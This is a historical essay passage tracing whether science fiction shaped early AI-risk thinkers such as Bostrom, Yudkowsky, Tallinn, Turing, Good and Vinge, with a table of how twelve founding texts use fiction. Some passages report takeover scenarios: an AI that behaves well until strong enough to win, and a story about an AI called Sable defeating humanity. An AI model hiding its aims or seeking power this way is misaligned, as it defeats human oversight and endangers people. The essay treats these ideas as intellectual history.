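Bostrom's denial carries more weight because he had already described his reading before science fiction came up in the interview. When Raskin asked what he had read while growing up, Bostrom named classical literature, Schopenhauer and Nietzsche, and said he had read the philosophers in German. Until he was about fifteen he took no interest in books, because he associated them with school, which he detested. He spent his free time inventing games with friends.

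Bostrom had told Khatchadourian much the same in 2015. In 1989 he wandered into a library, found an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy, and decided that he had wasted his life until then. He said he disliked science fiction because he had never been keen on stories that "just try to present 'wow' ideas", which he compared to films that rely on stunts. For him, the important question was whether we can find sufficient reason to change how probable we think something is.

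The two interviews, about eleven years apart, agree on the library, the book and the distaste. Bostrom also told the story of the anthology on Swedish radio, where he said he read it under an apple tree in his grandparents' garden. In Khatchadourian's version, he read it in a forest clearing. Like Darwin with Malthus, he seems to have remembered the book better than the circumstances in which he read it.

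He did have a motive to keep science fiction out of the story, since he wanted academics to take the subject seriously. That motive was probably weaker in 2026 than in 2015, because by then governments and companies were taking it seriously. People close to him don't seem to find the admission embarrassing either. In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, said that he had enjoyed Vinge and that *A Fire Upon the Deep* was probably one of his favourite books.

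Bostrom's poem "Requiem" is better evidence than any of these statements. He wrote it in Swedish in 1995, the year before he found the Extropians. In Bostrom's summary, reported by Khatchadourian, a brave general oversleeps, rides after his departed troops, hears a jet plane overhead and realises that courage is no match for machines. In the full text, which Bostrom read out on the radio, the general hands over his command to higher forms of existence, including artificial neural networks and medicated superhumans. He isn't alarmed. He can count on his state pension, and he whistles a tune.

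In 1995 Bostrom already thought that machines would surpass people, and he was wry about it rather than frightened. Bostrom himself is the source for the poem's date, and a printed copy from the time would be stronger evidence. If the date is right, he held the first of the four beliefs that make up AI risk concern before he met the people who might have passed it on to him.

Bostrom could have found the idea in the technical literature. He has said that when the army called him up, he sat in the waiting room with a volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 work that helped revive research on neural networks. He later studied AI at university in Gothenburg.

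### What the Extropians talked about

Bostrom came across the Extropians in 1996 through links on the website of Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede who later worked at his institute. He has said that he had long expected AI or biomedicine to transform human life but had never met anyone else who was interested. By this account, he found people on the Extropians' mailing list who shared his interest. He may also have picked up ideas there that other members had taken from novels.

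Bostrom has described the list as a place where people talked about "science fiction, future technologies, society" and all sorts of random things. He wrote this in January 2023 in *Apology for an Old Email*, where he apologised for a racist message he had sent to the list 26 years earlier. He listed science fiction first, though nobody had asked him about it.

The surviving messages could show how often the subject came up, but only from about the time Bostrom arrived. In August 1996 the list's co-founder, Max More, told members that nobody had archived its first five years and that the current archive was a couple of weeks old. The archive therefore cannot show what the founding members took from novels before then.

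The surviving records suggest that fiction was a regular subject but not the main one. In December 1996, Sullivan's *META* proposed thirteen labels for subject lines so that readers could sort their mail. One was LIT, for literature, and four were for jokes and rubbish. *Extropians*, a subject index for one month's mail, apparently August 2000, covers 1,633 messages. Only one of its first seventeen subject lines names a work of fiction, *Ghostwatch*, a BBC ghost story from 1992. Another advertises *Robo Sapiens*, a nonfiction book about robots.

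This sample is too small to support a conclusion. Even a random sample with one hit in seventeen would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 29 percent, and this sample was not random because the index is alphabetical. Subject lines also don't show passing references, such as when Yudkowsky named possible futures after Vinge's novels. A proper count is possible because *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes about 256,000 messages searchable. Someone could compare how often members cited novelists and scientists, and check which of those threads Bostrom joined.

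The list also contained plenty of argument. In 2023 a blogger read through the old messages for *a double feature on the extropians* and was constantly surprised at how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the members had already covered in 1996. Those members included the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Bostrom knew Vinge's ideas by September 1998. Finney (1998) quotes Hanson's complaint that when he and More had disputed the timing of Vinge's Singularity, Vinge simply referred More to his reply to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom and Vinge had evidently been arguing directly. This shows that Bostrom knew Vinge's theory, but not that he had read Vinge's novels. The evidence also comes late, since *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997) had already proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction, on the ground that technology was advancing exponentially.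 Its epigraph comes from *Macbeth*. Bostrom dated the paper 9 April 1997 but revised it that October and again in September 1998, so any given sentence may have been written after the original date.

Bostrom later became famous for the belief that a capable machine with a badly stated goal is dangerous. His early version of it, in the December 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, looks like philosophy, because it depends on whether knowing the good is enough to make someone want it. Philosophers have argued about that for centuries, and a graduate student in philosophy would have known David Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Robots in popular fiction, by contrast, more often rebel out of resentment or the will to live.

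Bostrom played down fiction in his public writing at the time. In *What Is Transhumanism?* (1998), he credited the new way of thinking about humanity's future to "leading computer scientists, neuroscientists, nanotechnologists" and other researchers. He mentioned no novelists there, though he knew that members of the list discussed science fiction. He had recently co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism respectable in universities. His 2023 apology is the better guide to what the members talked about, because he had nothing to gain by mentioning science fiction in it.

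The critics' best argument about Bostrom is therefore that, without science fiction, people who hoped to live forever and settle the galaxy might never have gathered in one place. If they hadn't, Bostrom would have remained alone with his ideas for longer and would probably have written about superintelligence later. Science fiction would then have indirectly influenced when he worked on the idea and with whom, but nothing in the record so far shows that a story changed what he thought.

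### *The Matrix* and the simulation argument

Bostrom's other famous idea, the simulation argument, says that we may be living in a computer simulation. It has also raised suspicions of science fiction influence because it resembles *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people's bodies in vats and feed their brains an illusion. The argument is not about AI risk, but one of his denials can be checked against dates here.

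The dates do not rule out *The Matrix* as an influence on Bostrom's simulation argument. The film came out in March 1999. On 13 March 2001 Bostrom summarised the argument on the list and referred to "my paper", and that December he announced the paper there with an abstract (Bostrom 2001, *The Simulation Argument*). The *Philosophical Quarterly* published it in 2003. When Raskin asked whether the paper had come out before the film, Bostrom said that it had not. He said that he had been thinking about the idea for a while before the 2001 draft, that the film did not inspire it, and that he didn't know whether he had seen the film on release.

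The content is better evidence. Bostrom's argument has no vats. He imagines that our descendants might run detailed simulations of their ancestors, whose minds would themselves be programs, and he asks what share of all people like us would then be simulated. Let *s* be the share of civilisations at our stage that survive long enough to run such simulations, *w* the share of those that want to, and *n* the average number that each willing civilisation runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as the real history did, the simulated share is:

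*swn* / (*swn* + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives, that one in a hundred of the survivors wants to run simulations, and that each of those runs a million. Then *swn* is 100, and the simulated share is 100/101, or about 99 percent. So either almost no civilisation survives to that stage, or almost none of the survivors wants to run simulations, or nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, but the argument doesn't show which.

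A viewer could not have got Bostrom's simulation argument from *The Matrix*, and Bostrom already had most of the ideas behind it. In 1998 he estimated that matching a human brain would take 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. His doctoral thesis was about the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to infer how long humanity will last from a person's place among all the people who will ever live. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested in the early 1990s that we are probably in a simulation. The film may have prompted Bostrom or someone he talked to, and the dates allow it, but he had sources closer to his argument.

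### Good-story bias

In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom argued that fiction distorts beliefs about the future, an effect he called "good-story bias". People get much of what they hear about the future from films, television and novels, so the futures in those stories feel familiar and therefore plausible. But storytellers pick events that are fun to watch, so he expected people to overrate dramatic futures and underrate dull ones, such as everyone dying suddenly, without warning and with nobody to take over. He recommended shifting some probability from the dramatic futures to the dull ones, and thought this might raise the total estimated risk of extinction, because stories tend to have survivors.

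He wrote about "our" intuitions and did not exempt people who avoid science fiction. If he is right, someone who has never read a novel about robots can still absorb a sense of what is plausible from friends who have. Critics suspect that he was influenced in this indirect way himself.

Good-story bias could also count against Bostrom's own concern about AI. Machines that turn on their makers have been a popular subject in fiction since *R.U.R.*, so the bias should have made that danger seem likelier than it is. Bostrom could reply that the AI he worries about would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and would then win quickly, which makes a poor story. Both points are fair. The bias can make people overestimate or underestimate the danger, depending on how they describe it, and the theory gives no way to measure how large the correction should be.

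Stories may influence which danger a person studies more than how probable they think it is. According to Khatchadourian, *Superintelligence* began as a book about existential risks in general, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. Bostrom lost interest in many of those, while the AI chapter "grew and grew" until he moved it to its own file. A critic could ask whether AI held his attention because it made the best story. Bostrom would presumably answer that there was more to say about it, and nobody has evidence to settle the matter.

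### How Jaan Tallinn found the subject

Tallinn's route is easier to trace because it runs through the writing of one man, Yudkowsky. By 2007 Tallinn had made a fortune from Skype and was looking for something else to do. That year, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (winter 2018), he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky had announced in November 1996. Yudkowsky begins with the first self-copying molecule, moves quickly through the history of life and civilisation, and writes that "in less than thirty years, it will end".

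Tallinn then discovered that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand pieces. Yudkowsky was writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. At the end of April 2026, Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, that he had written a program to collect Yudkowsky's posts and sort them by date. The program also noted whether each link was worth following and cut off the comments at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Popular Science says that Tallinn spent the better part of a year reading. When he realised that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read, he emailed him.

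Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky told Popular Science that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts", and that this was very rare. Tallinn then wrote Yudkowsky's institute a cheque for $5,000.

At a conference in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn said that he had been persuaded mainly by recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. He credited the idea to I. J. Good and said he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He also said that he looks for a bug in an argument, as a programmer would, and gives the conclusion some probability if he can't find one. His remark about Good deserves more trust than this account of his method, because he identified a specific argument and where he read it, while anyone could have guessed that a programmer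 would describe himself this way.

The accounts conflict on several details:

- The year. Popular Science gives 2007. Tallinn told Hsu "2008, or was it even 2007". A long spell of reading before a meeting in 2009 fits 2008 slightly better.
- His job. Popular Science has him cashing in his shares after eBay bought Skype in 2005 and then casting about. He told Hsu that he was still at Skype.
- The first text. Popular Science names the 1996 essay, and his account on stage puts the persuading argument in the later blog posts.
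- The cause. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, an article in Fortune, says that investing in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns".

The dates rule out Kahn's version. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and Tallinn told Hsu that he had known Hassabis since about 2011. By then he had already met Yudkowsky and given money to his institute. Before the 2009 meeting, in an email that Popular Science quotes without a date, Tallinn had called preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence "one of the top tasks for humanity". Kahn introduces the claim with "Like Musk", and may have fitted Tallinn's history to Elon Musk's.

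DeepMind probably made Tallinn's worry more pressing. In an earlier interview with Hsu, Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (April 2020), he said that at DeepMind he had constantly struggled between fascination with the inventions and a sense that each one took years off the time remaining.

The disagreement about the first text is easy to resolve, because one text could have caught Tallinn's interest before another convinced him. But the distinction matters for tracing the influence of fiction, because "Staring into the Singularity" is Yudkowsky's essay closest to Vinge. Its opening might frighten a reader in 2007, but it argued for hurrying toward the Singularity. Yudkowsky's later posts explained why a self-improving AI could be deadly, and he set out the argument about self-improvement most fully on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in a debate with Hanson. The 1996 essay therefore explains Tallinn's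 curiosity better than his alarm.

### Tallinn's own reading

Tallinn told Hsu's podcast that as a boy behind the Iron Curtain he was "a massive nerd" who mostly read books, but he didn't say which ones. He could easily have read science fiction in Estonia, since Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers had many readers in the Soviet Union, but he hasn't said that he did.

When an interviewer asked Tallinn for his favourite book, he said none stood out, then mentioned two. The transcript garbles both titles, but he almost certainly meant Robert Charles Wilson's *Spin* (2005), in which unknown beings seal off the Earth from the stars, and Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), in which a computer program carries out its dead creator's plans and recruits people to help. *Daemon* is much closer to Tallinn's concerns than anything Bostrom has mentioned reading.

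Neither title is evidence of influence. Tallinn didn't say when he read them, and both came out only shortly before he found Yudkowsky. He explained that *Spin* came to mind because he had been talking about it the day before. His answer does show that he likes science fiction and doesn't hide it. That makes him a more credible witness, because in Manifold's 2020 interview he had complained that people concerned about AI risk keep hearing that "this is just science fiction".

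In the same interview he used a story himself to explain why a superintelligent AI might spare humanity. The AI could not be sure that it was the first of its kind in the universe, and if it expected to deal with others, it might benefit from being known to treat weaker beings well when it could easily do so. In the story, by the blogger Scott Alexander, a newly awakened AI wonders about this. By the time of the interview, he had worried about AI for more than ten years, so he was using the story as an illustration.

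### From Vinge to the institutes

Tallinn is the last person in a chain that starts with a novelist. The documents get better towards the end of it.

| Link | What passed along it | Evidence | Without this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's story-writing to his comment on page 47 | The idea that nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own | Vinge's later recollection | Unknown |
| Page 47 to Yudkowsky, 1996 | The same idea, and a life's work | A dated message from 1996 and his account of 1998 | He would probably have met the idea soon afterwards |
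| Yudkowsky's writing to Tallinn, 2007–2009 | Curiosity, then the argument from self-improvement | Tallinn's email and both men's recollections | He might have met the argument years later |
| Tallinn to the institutes, from 2009 | Money and reputation | Reported donations and his role as co-founder | Some of the institutes already existed |

Every link in this chain is plausible, and the two in the middle are well documented. But the idea Yudkowsky found on page 47 was about the limits of prediction, while Good's argument about self-improvement persuaded Tallinn. The chain breaks in the same way as the one from Asimov to Russell's student.

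The case for an indirect influence on Tallinn could still hold if Yudkowsky first took his belief in fast self-improvement from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because the novel would then have contributed to the argument that moved Tallinn. The evidence doesn't settle whether he did, but his earliest known argument for the belief doesn't rest on the novel, which may only have made the idea vivid to him.

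Vinge's idea about prediction did reach Tallinn. When an interviewer on Hsu's podcast asked how he pictured the future, Tallinn spoke of "Vingean uncertainty", because he expects processes smarter than he is to dominate it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues use the same phrase, so Tallinn could have picked it up without reading Vinge.

The idea that a superhuman AI would be unpredictable doesn't alarm people unless they also hold some belief about what it would do. Tallinn told Manifold that around 2010 a prominent AI developer used the idea to argue that work on safety was pointless, saying such an AI would be as unpredictable to us as we are to rabbits. Tallinn asked why, in that case, he was working on a project to randomise the world. In 1996, Yudkowsky had combined the same idea with a call to hurry.

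Tallinn's donations are the best documented part of the chain of influence. By 2018, according to Popular Science, he had given more than $600,000 to Yudkowsky's institute and more than $310,000 to Bostrom's. He had also put close to $200,000 into starting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had founded their institutes years before Tallinn donated to them.

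At Cambridge, Tallinn's reputation mattered as well as his money. The philosopher Huw Price, who started the centre with him and the astronomer Martin Rees, had heard the arguments about AI many times. By Tallinn's account, Price began to take them seriously because someone known for practical work in software did. Rees needed even less persuading about catastrophe in general, since he had published a book on the subject, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. The centre might still exist without Vinge, perhaps with less interest in AI.

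Vinge also reached the next generation directly. Nate Soares told Raskin that he and Vinge both attended a summit on AI alignment in 2015.

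## What the founding texts cite, and why

In their published work, the founders also named many of the books and papers they used. Reference lists have an advantage over interviews because authors write them at the time and can't adjust them twenty years later. But authors cite sources to support an argument, and seldom to record what first gave them an idea, so the lists' value as evidence depends on how closely citation follows influence.

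### How much a citation shows

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts examined scientific papers and reported in *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) that the bibliographies listed very little of what had influenced the papers. In *Problems of citation analysis* (2010), they reported that articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, also left most of the influence on them uncited. Authors cited some types of influential article and left out others. If scientists leave out whole types of scientific article, they may well leave out novels, which few journals expect to see in a bibliography.

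*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2018 survey of people who had published papers in 2015. The researchers asked each author how much two of the works cited in the paper had influenced the choices made in the research. They received answers from 9,380 authors in 15 fields, covering 17,154 citations. Excluding self-citations, 53.6 percent of the cited works had had at most a minor influence, such as adding a sentence or two to the discussion. Only 17.6 percent had shaped a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory, or motivated the whole project.

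The chance that a cited work had a major influence on the paper citing it rose with the work's citation count, from about 6 percent for works cited once to 16 percent for those cited a thousand times and 21 percent for those cited ten thousand times. Even for the best-known papers in a field, then, about four citations in five did not mark a major influence.

These answers are self-reports, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for one kind of error by showing a random group of authors how often others had cited the work they were asked about. This didn't measurably change the influence the authors reported, so they were probably not exaggerating the influence of prestigious papers. The test can't detect an influence that an author never noticed. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted finished the survey, and it asked about research literature,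 so the figures may not apply to novels.

Together, the studies suggest that whether an author cites a story is only weak evidence of whether it influenced them. To illustrate with made-up rates, suppose authors cite 30 percent of the novels that influenced them and 10 percent of the novels they know that did not. Suppose also that a historian, before looking at the references, puts the chance that a certain novel influenced a certain author at 20 percent. If the author cites the novel, the chance rises to about 43 percent. If not, it falls only to about 16 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for novels, but no plausible values would let a reference list settle the question alone.

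A citation usually shows that the author knew of the story by the time of publication. The sentence around it shows why the author cited the story, which is often more informative.

### Five uses of a story

An author who mentions fiction in a work on AI is usually doing one of five things:

- Crediting a source. The author says that the story supplied the idea, or prompted it.
- Illustrating a point that has its own argument.
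- Setting up a foil, which may be a mistaken picture of the danger or a solution that fails.
- Claiming ancestry. The author already holds the idea and names the story as an early version of it.
- Pointing out neglect. The author mentions that fiction deals with the subject in order to complain that scientists don't.

A citation is a claim of influence only when the author credits the source for the idea. Critics most easily mistake statements about an idea's ancestry for this kind of credit. An author who writes that an idea "goes back to" a Victorian novel seems to admit getting it there, but may have found the novel much later, while looking for an opening paragraph.

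These labels describe what a sentence does in the text, not the author's private reasons for writing it. One sentence can have two labels.

Twelve texts make a reasonable sample. Four are by people the founders cite as predecessors: Alan Turing's 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory"; Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964); Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965); and Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Five are by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, helped turn worry about AI into a research programme that ordinary machine learning researchers could join. The last two are the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and Amodei's essay of January 2026.

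| Text | What the author does with fiction | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 talk | Compares machines taking control with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* | Illustration |
| Wiener, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) | Uses "The Monkey's Paw" and other tales of wishes that go wrong | Illustration |
| Good, 1965 | Remarks that the point is seldom made outside science fiction | Neglect |
| Vinge, 1993 | Lists nine stories among thirty sources | Illustration, ancestry, foil |
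| Bostrom, "Existential Risks" (2002) | Warns that films distort our sense of which futures are likely | Foil |
| Bostrom, "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) | Begins with the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and includes Olaf Stapledon | Ancestry |
| Yudkowsky, chapter on AI and global risk (2008) | Describes pulp magazine covers with lustful alien monsters | Foil |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Opens with a fable, and treats Asimov's laws as a failed approach | Illustration, foil, neglect |
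| Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Mentions no story | None |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | Credits a campus novel, and uses myths, films and *Erewhon* | Source, illustration, foil, ancestry |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 book | Write their own story about an AI called Sable | Illustration |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Opens with a scene from *Contact* | Illustration |

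In the twelve texts, only Russell credits a story as a source, and it is David Lodge's comedy about literary critics. Science fiction may still have influenced others on the list. Turing and Good in particular need a closer look than a table allows.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

Turing argued in his 1951 talk that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

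*Erewhon* (1872) is a satire about a country whose people have destroyed their machines. The narrator, a traveller, reads the treatise that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines", in which a professor argues that machines evolve as animals do and will one day rule their makers. Turing cites the novel only as an illustration. He has already given his own reasons, which differ from Butler's because his machines learn by conversation rather than improving over generations.

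But Sara Turing's 1959 biography of her son gives better evidence that a story influenced him than the sentence alone does. She wrote that he read some fiction in his late teens and was particularly fond of *The Pickwick Papers* and *Erewhon*, and that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". Her account is specific, and she had no stake in any dispute about AI. It is also a guess, as "possibly" shows, and she might have made it after noticing that he cited the book.

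Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists nine works, including the three chapters of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* that contain "The Book of the Machines". The other eight are on logic, computing, philosophy and medicine. Turing also returned to Butler's idea of machines as a rival species, though without naming him. In a 1948 report he compared the prospect of thinking machines with that of another animal species superseding us, and in a 1951 talk he compared it with being superseded by the pig or the rat. He had another reason to have the book in mind, because P. N. Furbank, who became one of his closest friends, published a study of Butler in 1948, the year they met.

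Butler therefore quite likely influenced how Turing pictured the danger. Darwin is the obvious alternative source, since any educated person in 1948 could have thought of one species replacing another. Butler probably did not give Turing his reasons for thinking machines could be intelligent, because those came from Turing's own work on computation and learning machines.

*Erewhon* is also an awkward example of fiction because Butler first published the professor's argument in 1863 as a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, headed "Darwin among the Machines". He moved it into the novel nine years later. Yudkowsky found a novelist's argument in the commentary of a story collection, and Turing found an essay inside a novel. Both took away a piece of reasoning that didn't need a plot to convey it.

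### Good's remark about science fiction

Good's paper is the hardest to classify. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argues that it would set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the next two sentences, he calls it curious that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction and recommends sometimes taking the genre seriously.

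A critic can read this as an admission that Good learned of the intelligence explosion from stories and is telling scientists to read them, while a defender can read it as a complaint about scientists that mentions fiction only to show that the idea is easy to think of.

The wording favours the defender, because Good finds it curious how little is said on the subject outside fiction. He cites three references for his statement about the intelligence explosion and none for his remark about stories. A few lines later he recalls a plot, without naming its title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He treats the plot as an objection and answers that a machine could improve itself gradually until nobody would recognise it. He ends the passage by saying that his remarks may seem fanciful to some readers but deserve emphasis outside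 science fiction.

The dates don't settle whether fiction influenced Good. He had published the idea of an intelligence explosion six years earlier, in a 1959 report called "Speculations on perceptrons and other automata". According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), he wrote there that a good enough machine could design an even better one and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that it was important to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". His remark about fiction came later, as one would expect if he noticed the stories after having the idea, but also if he had read them as a boy and mentioned them only once he felt secure enough to do so.

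The idea appeared in science fiction before Good had it. In "The Machine", a story John W. Campbell published in 1935 under a pseudonym, the people of a distant planet build thinking machines and set one of them to making a better machine. It improves itself, slowly at first and then faster and faster. This is much closer to Good's argument than anything in Butler or Asimov. Good was eighteen when the story appeared, but no evidence connects him with it, and the plot he recalled in 1965 was different.

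Turing, with whom Good worked during the war, was another likely source. He expected thinking machines to improve quickly, though he doesn't seem to have described machines that design better machines. That idea was only one step further, and a mathematician used to reasoning about repeated processes could easily have reached it.

The remark is best labeled neglect. It shows that by 1964, when Good finished the paper, he knew that stories contained the idea, but it doesn't show when he learned this. A letter or reading note from before 1959 mentioning such a story would greatly strengthen the critic's reading.

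Good may have taken other things from stories, but he did not take fear from them. His opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." James Barrat, in an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* published by Gizmodo, complains that people who quote Good almost always omit this sentence and the condition that the machine be docile. In 1965 Good thought people should build the machine soon, so he lacked an important part of AI risk concern.

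Good also influenced fiction. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001*, which came out in 1968. Some of the resemblance between HAL and warnings about AI may therefore come from Good's paper, though critics who notice the resemblance assume that the film came first.

### Vinge's thirty sources

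Vinge wrote fiction himself and had no reason to avoid citing it. His 1993 essay is the only one of the twelve texts in which stories make up a large share of the references. Nine of its thirty numbered references are stories or novels, two of them his own. The other twenty-one include Good's paper, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, several works on the brain, a private communication, and a request for help finding something Good had written.

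Nine passages in the essay draw on particular works of fiction. Four use them as illustrations. Vinge mentions Greg Bear's "Blood Music", for instance, to illustrate how the great changes might happen within hours, and he cited it for much the same purpose in a 2005 talk. In two more, he argues against an idea from the fiction. The law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* forbids building a machine in the likeness of a human mind, and Vinge replies that such a law would only ensure that someone else built it first. He objects to Asimov's Laws because rules strict enough to be safe would, he argues, make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

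The remaining three passages are claims of ancestry, though in one Vinge comes close to making a claim about origins. He writes that recognition of the coming upheaval spread through the 1960s, 70s and 80s, and cites four works to show it. Three are stories, and two of the four are his own, so they are poor evidence of how far the idea had spread. He then suggests that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the upheaval, because those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

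This matches his comment on page 47, where he describes the same obstacle. The claim is that writing fiction led people to the idea, which is little evidence about whether reading fiction did. A writer who tries and fails to work out what would follow from a superhuman mind has done some reasoning, even if the purpose was to finish a story.

The essay's argument depends little on the nine stories, which supply some vivid examples and the passage about the wall. Vinge bases his forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 on the trend in computer hardware, for which he cites Moravec. He bases his case for a runaway on an analogy with evolution and on Good.

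One of the nine, *The Tale of the Big Computer*, is by a scientist. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, published it under the name Olof Johannesson. Scientists and novelists in this field have long traded ideas, so it is hard to tell from a list of titles where an idea started.

### Papers for colleagues and books for the public

Bostrom used fiction differently as his purpose changed. In his 2002 paper on existential risk, he mentioned films to warn readers that they can distort our sense of which risks are likely, an effect he called the good-story bias. His 2005 history of transhumanism began with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a poem about four thousand years old in which a Sumerian king seeks immortality, and worked forward through Stapledon's novels and the essays of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. It also discussed Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but as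 a picture of what transhumanists do not want. Citing a work as a forerunner doesn't show that it influenced the writer, since nobody supposes that Bostrom became interested in life extension because of *Gilgamesh*.

Bostrom uses fiction in three ways in *Superintelligence*. The fable of the sparrows is an illustration. He uses Asimov's laws as an example of trying to make a machine safe by writing rules for it, an approach he thinks would fail. He also jokes that it is embarrassing for our species that the laws "remained state-of-the-art for over half a century", a complaint about neglect much like Good's. He gives Asimov some credit, suggesting that Asimov probably designed the laws to fail in interesting ways so that he would have plots.

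Bostrom writes that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects" of the intelligence explosion (the passage is on Bookmate). He quotes Good's famous paragraph but stops after the words about control, just before Good mentions science fiction. Good would probably have qualified Bostrom's claim. Bostrom may mean that Good was the first to set the idea out as an argument, which could be true despite Campbell's story.

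Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in an academic volume that Bostrom co-edited. Early in the chapter, he uses fiction to illustrate a mistake. Pulp magazine covers used to show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky points out that the artist assumed a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find human women attractive, and he thinks people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to have human motives. To show how a process can seem harmless and then suddenly run away, he uses a historical example, Fermi's first nuclear reactor in Chicago. This fits the rule he had published the year before, that a story is not evidence.

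*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions no fiction. Amodei and his colleagues discuss accidents such as a machine damaging things its designers forgot to mention, or finding a way to earn its reward without doing the job. Their running example, an ordinary scientific thought experiment, is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. They also warn that talk of extreme scenarios can become "unnecessarily speculative". They wanted machine learning researchers to work on these problems without first accepting the full case about superintelligence, so the absence of fiction is better evidence of whom they were writing for than of what they had read.

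Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for the general public, and he uses fiction more freely than any of the other authors except Vinge. He uses the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, to illustrate the danger of a badly stated goal. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" illustrates the danger that people will come to depend on machines and forget how to do things. Russell contrasts his own concern with Hollywood plots in which machines become conscious and hate people, because he thinks that what matters is a machine's competence. He presents *Erewhon* as an ancestor of the current debate, alongside a nonfiction warning from 1847, sixteen years before Butler's letter, in which a religious editor wrote that calculating machines might one day mend their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding.

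The citations vary with audience and genre. Historians of an idea look for ancestors, popular writers look for examples their readers will recognise, and people writing technical papers usually need neither. The citations can vary even within one person's work. In 2016 Amodei helped write a paper that contains no stories, and ten years later he began an essay with one.

### Fiction on purpose

The book by Yudkowsky and Soares contains far more fiction than any of the earlier texts because they wrote a long story for it. It uses fiction only as illustration. The story of Sable's rise is meant to help readers who accept the general argument but can't imagine how a computer program could defeat a whole species.

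The story of Sable is an odd choice given Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay, which warned about added detail and vivid examples. The story has dozens of details, including a particular company and a particular plan. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can forecast how a superintelligence would win, but that the outcome is easy to forecast, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. The story describes one possible route.

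The answer addresses the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares mistook the story for a forecast, but not the possibility that readers may become more certain of the outcome because the story was exciting. If Yudkowsky was right in 2007, the story will persuade some people for a bad reason, and he and Soares presumably judged that worth it.

Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer who may be chosen to meet an alien civilisation is asked what single question she would put to it, and she says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei takes his title from her answer and likens humanity's position with AI to the aliens' at that stage.

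The scene is an illustration that also supplied his vocabulary. It can't have been the source of his present concern, which is full of details about how AI companies train and test their models, and he had already worked on AI safety for about ten years. The film came out when he was in his teens and may have made him receptive to the thought that a civilisation might not survive its own inventions, but the essay contains no evidence either way. Sagan was an astronomer who had written about the same danger in nonfiction, so a reader could have met the thought without the film.

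Amodei describes another role for fiction, which none of the five labels covers. He notes that companies train AI models on huge amounts of text, including many stories in which AIs rebel, and that this might lead a model to expect itself to rebel. The stories would then affect how dangerous AI is, whether or not they influenced the people who worry about it.

### Hidden sources

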